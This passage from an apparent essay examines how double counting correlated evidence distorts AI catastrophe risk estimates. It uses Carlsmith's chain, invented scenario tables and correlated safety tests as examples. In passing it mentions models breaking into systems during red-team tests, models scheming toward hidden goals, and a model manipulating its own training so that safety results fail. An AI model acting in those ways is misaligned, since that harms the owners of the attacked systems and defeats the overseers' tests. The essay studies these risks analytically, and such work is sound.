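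The executives may still add evidence, because they see models and test results that outsiders don't. Their warnings are new evidence to the extent that they rest on this private information. Readers can rarely tell from a public endorsement how much it relies on what the executives have seen privately.

Surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. An average of a thousand answers doesn't show whether the respondents had many different reasons or the same few. If most of them rely on the same argument, a larger sample gives a better estimate of how many people accept it, but doesn't make it more likely to be sound. Experts who share an argument may all be too worried, for example if they assume recent trends will continue, or too calm, if they rely on the failure of past predictions of disaster.

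People can know the same arguments and reach very different conclusions. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, spent months discussing one another's reasons. At the end, the median expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Agreement within either group is harder to interpret, because the group's members may share a way of judging arguments as well as the arguments themselves.

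### How writers combine the evidence

Writers on AI risk more often give an overall probability than a list of evidence with a likelihood ratio for each item. A list would let readers check whether two items came from the same source. From an overall probability alone, readers can't tell whether the writer double counted, allowed for the overlap or never formally combined the items.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. This made his reasoning much easier to inspect.

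| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
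| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The calculation looks like naive Bayes because it is a long product, but it doesn't assume independence. For any three events, dependent or not:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

Carlsmith's method gives the wrong answer if someone estimates the probability of a step without assuming that the earlier ones happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance overall, but the second has an 80% chance if the first happens. The probability of both is 40%, but multiplying the two overall chances gives 25%. When steps tend to happen together, ignoring this makes the catastrophe look less likely, which is the opposite of the effect of double counting alarming evidence.

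The chain doesn't prevent double counting in the evidence behind each number. For example, the Hugging Face breach is some evidence for Carlsmith's third step, that it is hard to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. It also seems relevant to the fourth, that systems in use will seek power harmfully. But the fourth step already assumes the third is true, so it already includes part of the evidence from the breach. A writer who raises each number as if the other had stayed the same counts that part twice.

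There is no well-known measurement of how much double counting AI risk estimates contain. Enke and Zimmermann could measure it in their students because they knew the correct estimate for each container, but nobody knows the correct probability of an AI catastrophe. A similar experiment could still work without that probability. One group would read about the Irregular disclosures in four separate news stories, and another would read a single account that gave the same facts and explained the shared cause. If the first group gave a higher probability of catastrophe, the difference would show how much the presentation mattered.

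## What double counting does to a comparison of AI scenarios

We can see what double counting changes by using invented numbers, because then we know the correct answer. This example compares three scenarios. In A, a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) causes a catastrophe. In B, people misuse AI to cause one. In C, there is no catastrophe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats misalignment and misuse as separate routes, partly because misuse can begin with a system that works as intended. It adds that the routes can interact. Naive Bayes needs mutually exclusive scenarios, so a catastrophe with both causes counts as A here.

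### Two items of evidence

Item E is 4 times as probable under A as under B or C. Item F is 6 times as probable under B as under A or C. The two are conditionally independent, so a reader should count each once. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Prior for A / B / C | How the reader counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | E and F once (correct) | 36% | 55% | 9% |
| Equal | E and F twice | 30% | 68% | 2% |
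| Equal | E three times, F once | 90% | 8% | 1% |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | E and F once (correct) | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | E and F twice | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | E three times, F once | 82% | 8% | 10% |

With equal priors, counting both items twice keeps the scenarios in the right order but makes the reader too sure of B. It also lowers the probability of A from 36% to 30%, even though the reader also counted the evidence for A twice.

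With a prior of 80% for C, the same mistake changes which scenario comes first. B gets 60%, although C should still lead with 44%. If someone counts only E three times, perhaps after reading three articles about one incident, A comes first at 82% when it should be last.

### When first place changes hands

For any two scenarios X and Y, let k be the number of times the reader counts each item. The log-odds that the reader ends up with are:

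$$\log \frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} + \sum_{j} k_j \log \frac{P(E_j \mid X)}{P(E_j \mid Y)}$$

The order of X and Y is wrong if this sum has a different sign than it would with every k equal to 1. That can't happen when the priors are equal and the reader counts every item the same number of times, however many scenarios there are.

Repeating evidence unevenly is more dangerous because it can change which scenario ranks higher. A and B have equal priors in both halves of the table, so their order depends only on E and F. E favours A by 4 to 1, and F favours B by 6 to 1. Counting E more than about 1.29 times puts A ahead, because 4 to the power 1.29 is about 6. If F favoured B by 100 to 1 instead, A would not overtake B until the fourth count of E.

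Counting an item twice doesn't change the order of A and B if the item supports both equally. Suppose the only evidence is an item G that favours each of them over C by 5 to 1. With the 80% prior for C, counting G once gives 28% for A, 28% for B and 44% for C. Counting it twice gives 43%, 43% and 14%, so C is no longer the most probable, but A and B are still equal.

Double counting can also change the ranking when the prior opposes the evidence, as in the earlier examples with two hypotheses. C starts 8 to 1 ahead of B, and F favors B by 6 to 1, so counting F 1.16 times is enough to bring B level with C. A larger lead takes more overcounting to overturn. If C's prior were 98%, with 1% each for A and B, its correct probability after the evidence would be 91%. Counting both items twice would lower that to 65%, so C would still lead, but counting them a third time would put B ahead.

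The break-ins during Irregular's tests are probably the clearest real case of uneven repetition. They are evidence about what models do to systems that nobody meant them to attack. A reader who treats four companies' disclosures as four separate items, or who counts the Hugging Face breach again whenever another expert cites it, therefore adds support mostly to A. Unless the reader repeats the evidence about misuse just as often, A's probability rises relative to B's.

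The effect may be smaller than in the table, because a likelihood ratio of 4 for a single break-in may be far too high. The break-ins are partly evidence for B, since they show how well models can hack, and that skill would help a human attacker. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that evidence for one step of a route to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole route.

Benchmarks are more like item G, since both kinds of catastrophe require capable AI. Treating ten correlated scores as independent leaves A and B in the same order and lowers the probability of C. C remains the most probable only if it started far enough ahead.

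Many forecasters consider one scenario much more likely than the other. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of the less likely scenario was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. These medians may already include some double counting. But if a piece of evidence favored that scenario 6 to 1, the median expert would have to count it two extra times to get above 50%, and the median superforecaster four extra times. One extra count would raise the expert's probability from 3% to 16%, which is a large change in confidence, but the same scenario would still be more likely.

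### Five clean tests

Suppose a developer initially gives a 20% probability that a new model is misaligned, and the model then passes five tests. A misaligned model is a third as likely as a safe one to pass each test.

If the tests are independent given the hypothesis, the odds of misalignment fall from 1:4 to 1:972, a probability of 0.1%. But a misaligned model that passes one test may pass all five for the same reason. In that case, the five results provide only as much evidence as one, and the odds fall only to 1:12, a probability of 7.7%.

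The model is probably safe in both cases, so the order of the hypotheses is the same, but the decision may differ. If the developer delays the release whenever the probability of misalignment is above 1%, it would release the model based on the first calculation and delay it based on the second.

A threshold as low as 1% makes sense when a mistake would do much more harm than a precaution. Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm but would prevent 100 units if the model is misaligned. If the probability of misalignment is 7.7%, releasing the model without the delay has an expected harm of 7.7 units, so the delay is well justified. At 0.1%, the expected harm falls to 0.1 units, which is less than the harm from the delay. In practice, developers may have no probability to compare with a threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk are qualitative,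 which makes them hard to use for setting thresholds.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about this mistake on a larger scale. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research that shows whether the next generation of agents is safe. In their example, the agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave, the real probability of scheming is much higher than ten independent papers would suggest. The overall assessment could then be dangerously wrong even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

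A modest correlation can also make unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 AI advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong on roughly one question in 20 million. This rises to about one in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2, and about one in 66 with a correlation of 0.5. The simulation doesn't show how correlated real advisers are.

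More tests would help the developer only if they had different weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar point about safety techniques, which are especially valuable when they fail for different reasons from the others. Suppose the five tests amount to one, and the developer adds two more that are each as strong as the first. If a misaligned model could pass the new tests only for new, unrelated reasons, they would lower the probability from 7.7% to 0.9%.

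### Mainly confidence, or the order as well

Double counting probably distorts confidence more than it distorts the ranking of scenarios. Counting shared evidence twice nearly always makes confidence inaccurate, but it changes the ranking only if the repetition is uneven or the prior opposes the evidence, and then only if the gap between scenarios is small enough. And if the correct probabilities are nearly equal, choosing the second most likely scenario is only a mild mistake.

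A comparison can be more useful than the probabilities behind it, as a project on another one-off question shows. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines more than 200 indicators to estimate how likely it is that humans, chickens, 2024 language models and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, are conscious. The paper doesn't endorse the resulting probabilities, such as 8% for the language models, because they depend heavily on the prior, but it tentatively endorses the comparisons between systems.

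Purely for illustration, the table adjusts their likelihood ratios as if the model had counted all its evidence exactly twice. The correct ratios would then be the square roots of the reported ones. Both probability columns start from the project's prior of one in six.

| System | Reported likelihood ratio | Probability | Square root of the ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.33 | 85% | 5.3 | 52% |
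| Chickens | 4.6 | 48% | 2.1 | 30% |
| 2024 language models | 0.43 | 8% | 0.66 | 12% |
| ELIZA | 0.05 | 1% | 0.22 | 4% |

The probabilities change a great deal, but the order of the four systems stays the same. That order ranks the systems on a single hypothesis, while someone comparing misalignment with misuse needs to rank different hypotheses. The researchers also checked that the order stayed the same under different priors, but this is a weak test, because changing a shared prior can't reorder systems whose likelihood ratios stay the same. If the model double-counted the evidence about chickens more than the evidence about language models, the gap between them could also be wrong.

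The argument from mild mistakes is also limited to near ties. Counting E three times puts A ahead of C, even though the correct calculation makes C twice as likely as A. The more often someone repeats an item, the larger the gap it can reverse.

One argument that double counting can also change the ranking of scenarios is based on how people learn about AI. A dramatic incident produces many reports, while a year without catastrophe produces none, so evidence is unlikely to be repeated equally for each scenario. The comparison between A and B may also matter most in practice, since they call for different precautions. If someone starts with similar probabilities for both, a small imbalance in repetition is enough to reverse their order.

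But people can notice obvious repetition, as many of the students in Enke and Zimmermann's study did, and this is easier when a press report names its source. A reader can also check which piece of evidence the ranking depends on. If B stays ahead of A even when the reader counts the best evidence for A four times, the reader has little reason to work out how much the reports about A overlap.

Neither side of this argument shows that an error in confidence is harmless. Domingos and Pazzani themselves note that zero-one loss doesn't fit problems where some mistakes, such as telling an ill patient that he is healthy, are worse than others. To pick the more likely of two hypotheses, an estimate only has to fall on the correct side of 50%, but a decision may depend on a different threshold.

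*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) analyzes how to combine probabilities reported by two sources. If both report 80%, starting from even odds, the correct combined probability is 94% when their evidence is independent and 80% when they have the same evidence. Both results are above 50%, but only the first would justify acting under a rule that requires more than 90%. Tammet and colleagues prove that several common ways of combining two reports always lead to the same choice at a threshold of 50%.

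The usual measures of error give different weight to different thresholds. If p is the correct probability and q the stated one, the extra log-loss in bits equals the extra cost of bad decisions, added up over every threshold c:

$$\text{extra log-loss} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{extra cost of acting on } q \text{ instead of } p \text{ at threshold } c}{c\,(1-c)\ln 2}\,dc$$

A 1% threshold gets about 25 times as much weight as a 50% threshold. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so it can make mistakes about small risks look trivial.

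| Mistake | Squared error | Extra log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stating 68% for scenario B instead of 55% | 0.018 | 0.06 bits |
| Stating 0.1% for misalignment instead of 7.7% | 0.006 | 0.37 bits |

Squared error penalizes the mistake about misalignment a third as heavily as the mistake about B, while log-loss penalizes it almost seven times as heavily. Only the mistake about misalignment changes whether the developer delays the release.

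### One likelihood ratio for each shared cause

Recalibration requires past cases with known outcomes, but some other corrections don't. One is to group pieces of evidence by their shared cause, as the early diagnosis programs did with symptoms, and give each group a single likelihood ratio. In the example with three reports of E, this restores the correct probabilities of 22%, 33% and 44%.

Correcting for double counting requires tracing each report to its source and recording what the reports share. Knowing how much each pair overlaps isn't always enough. Tammet and colleagues give an example with three arguments for the same answer, where the first shares a premise with the second and the second shares a different premise with the third. The probability that at least one argument holds is 90%, but combining the arguments two at a time, with only a number for each overlap, gives 83%.

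The group's likelihood ratio must also reflect all the evidence in the group. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) used problems with exact answers to test the advice to count each source once. Two sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The table gives the average squared distance from the correct probability.

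| Correlation between reports from one source | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Count only each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority as one report | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

Keeping only the earliest report did more harm than double counting unless the correlation was fairly high. Taking the majority was better because it used all three reports. For the same reason, someone who has read OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach shouldn't discard METR and Redwood's report.

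A correction can also discount overlap that the reader has already allowed for. Shao and colleagues gave language models the same problems and told them how the reports arose. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave nearly perfect probabilities without further help. When the reports were independent, telling these models to count only each source's earliest report raised their average squared error by 0.044, because they followed the instruction and ignored each source's later reports.

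Grouping fails when nobody recognises the shared cause. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI-written research can share errors through the agents' training, human reviewers' biases and common methods, and that some of these links will be unknown. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, an older study reissued in 2013, found the same problem in a system for diagnosing lymph-node disease. The system's builders had grouped the obviously related features, but subtler dependencies remained, and the probabilities were still too extreme.

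### A discount on the log-odds

A reader who can't trace every source could instead shrink the total weight of the evidence, as some of the early diagnosis programs did. But without past cases, the reader must judge how much the evidence overlaps, which is the same judgement that made grouping difficult. A single multiplier can also leave the order wrong, as in the heart disease example. When E counts three times and F once, multiplying all the log-likelihood ratios by one third gives A 29%, B 13% and C 58%. C is first again, but A is still wrongly ahead of B because the discount also weakens F.

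A single discount can't fully correct for partial overlap, even when both sources are equally affected. Tammet and colleagues simulated two reports that each combined one shared observation with one of its own. The best single multiplier was 0.6, and it still left an extra log-loss of 0.044 bits per question. Someone who bet on 100 such questions using that multiplier would end up with about a twentieth of the wealth of someone who used the correct probabilities. The right discount differs from question to question because it depends on what the separate observations show.

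Discounting each group separately avoids weakening F. As with the ten measurements that shared an error, n equally strong sources with a correlation of r count as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. Shao and colleagues credit this formula to Clemen and Winkler. It is exact for normally distributed errors but approximate for other kinds of evidence. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula counts three agreeing reports as 1.88 independent ones, whereas the exact figure in Shao and colleagues' yes-or-no problems is 1.70.

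### Several degrees of overlap

If nobody knows r, the reader can calculate the result for several values. The next table shows the formula's results for the three reports of E, with the 80% prior for C, and for the five clean tests.

| Correlation | A / B / C after three reports of E and one of F | Misalignment after five clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% / 8% / 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 49% / 22% / 29% | 2.0% |
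| 0.6 | 32% / 29% / 39% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 22% / 33% / 44% | 7.7% |

Often it's enough to know whether the correlation is above or below a certain value. A comes first if the correlation is below 0.5, and C comes first if it is above. For the clean tests, any correlation above 0.18 puts the probability of misalignment over the 1% threshold, so the developer only has to decide whether the correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.18. If it could, the range of plausible correlations doesn't settle whether to delay the release, and someone still has to choose how cautious to be.

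Assuming independence can make a worst-case risk estimate too low or too high. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) calculates the highest possible probability that an agent breaks a rule, given what is known about the correlations between inputs. A simulation that assumed independence underestimated this probability when nothing was known about the correlations, and overestimated it when the inputs had a known medium or high correlation.

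A table of pairwise correlations can also miss some overlap. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of research papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every safety result that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time, even if those results were independent for earlier models.
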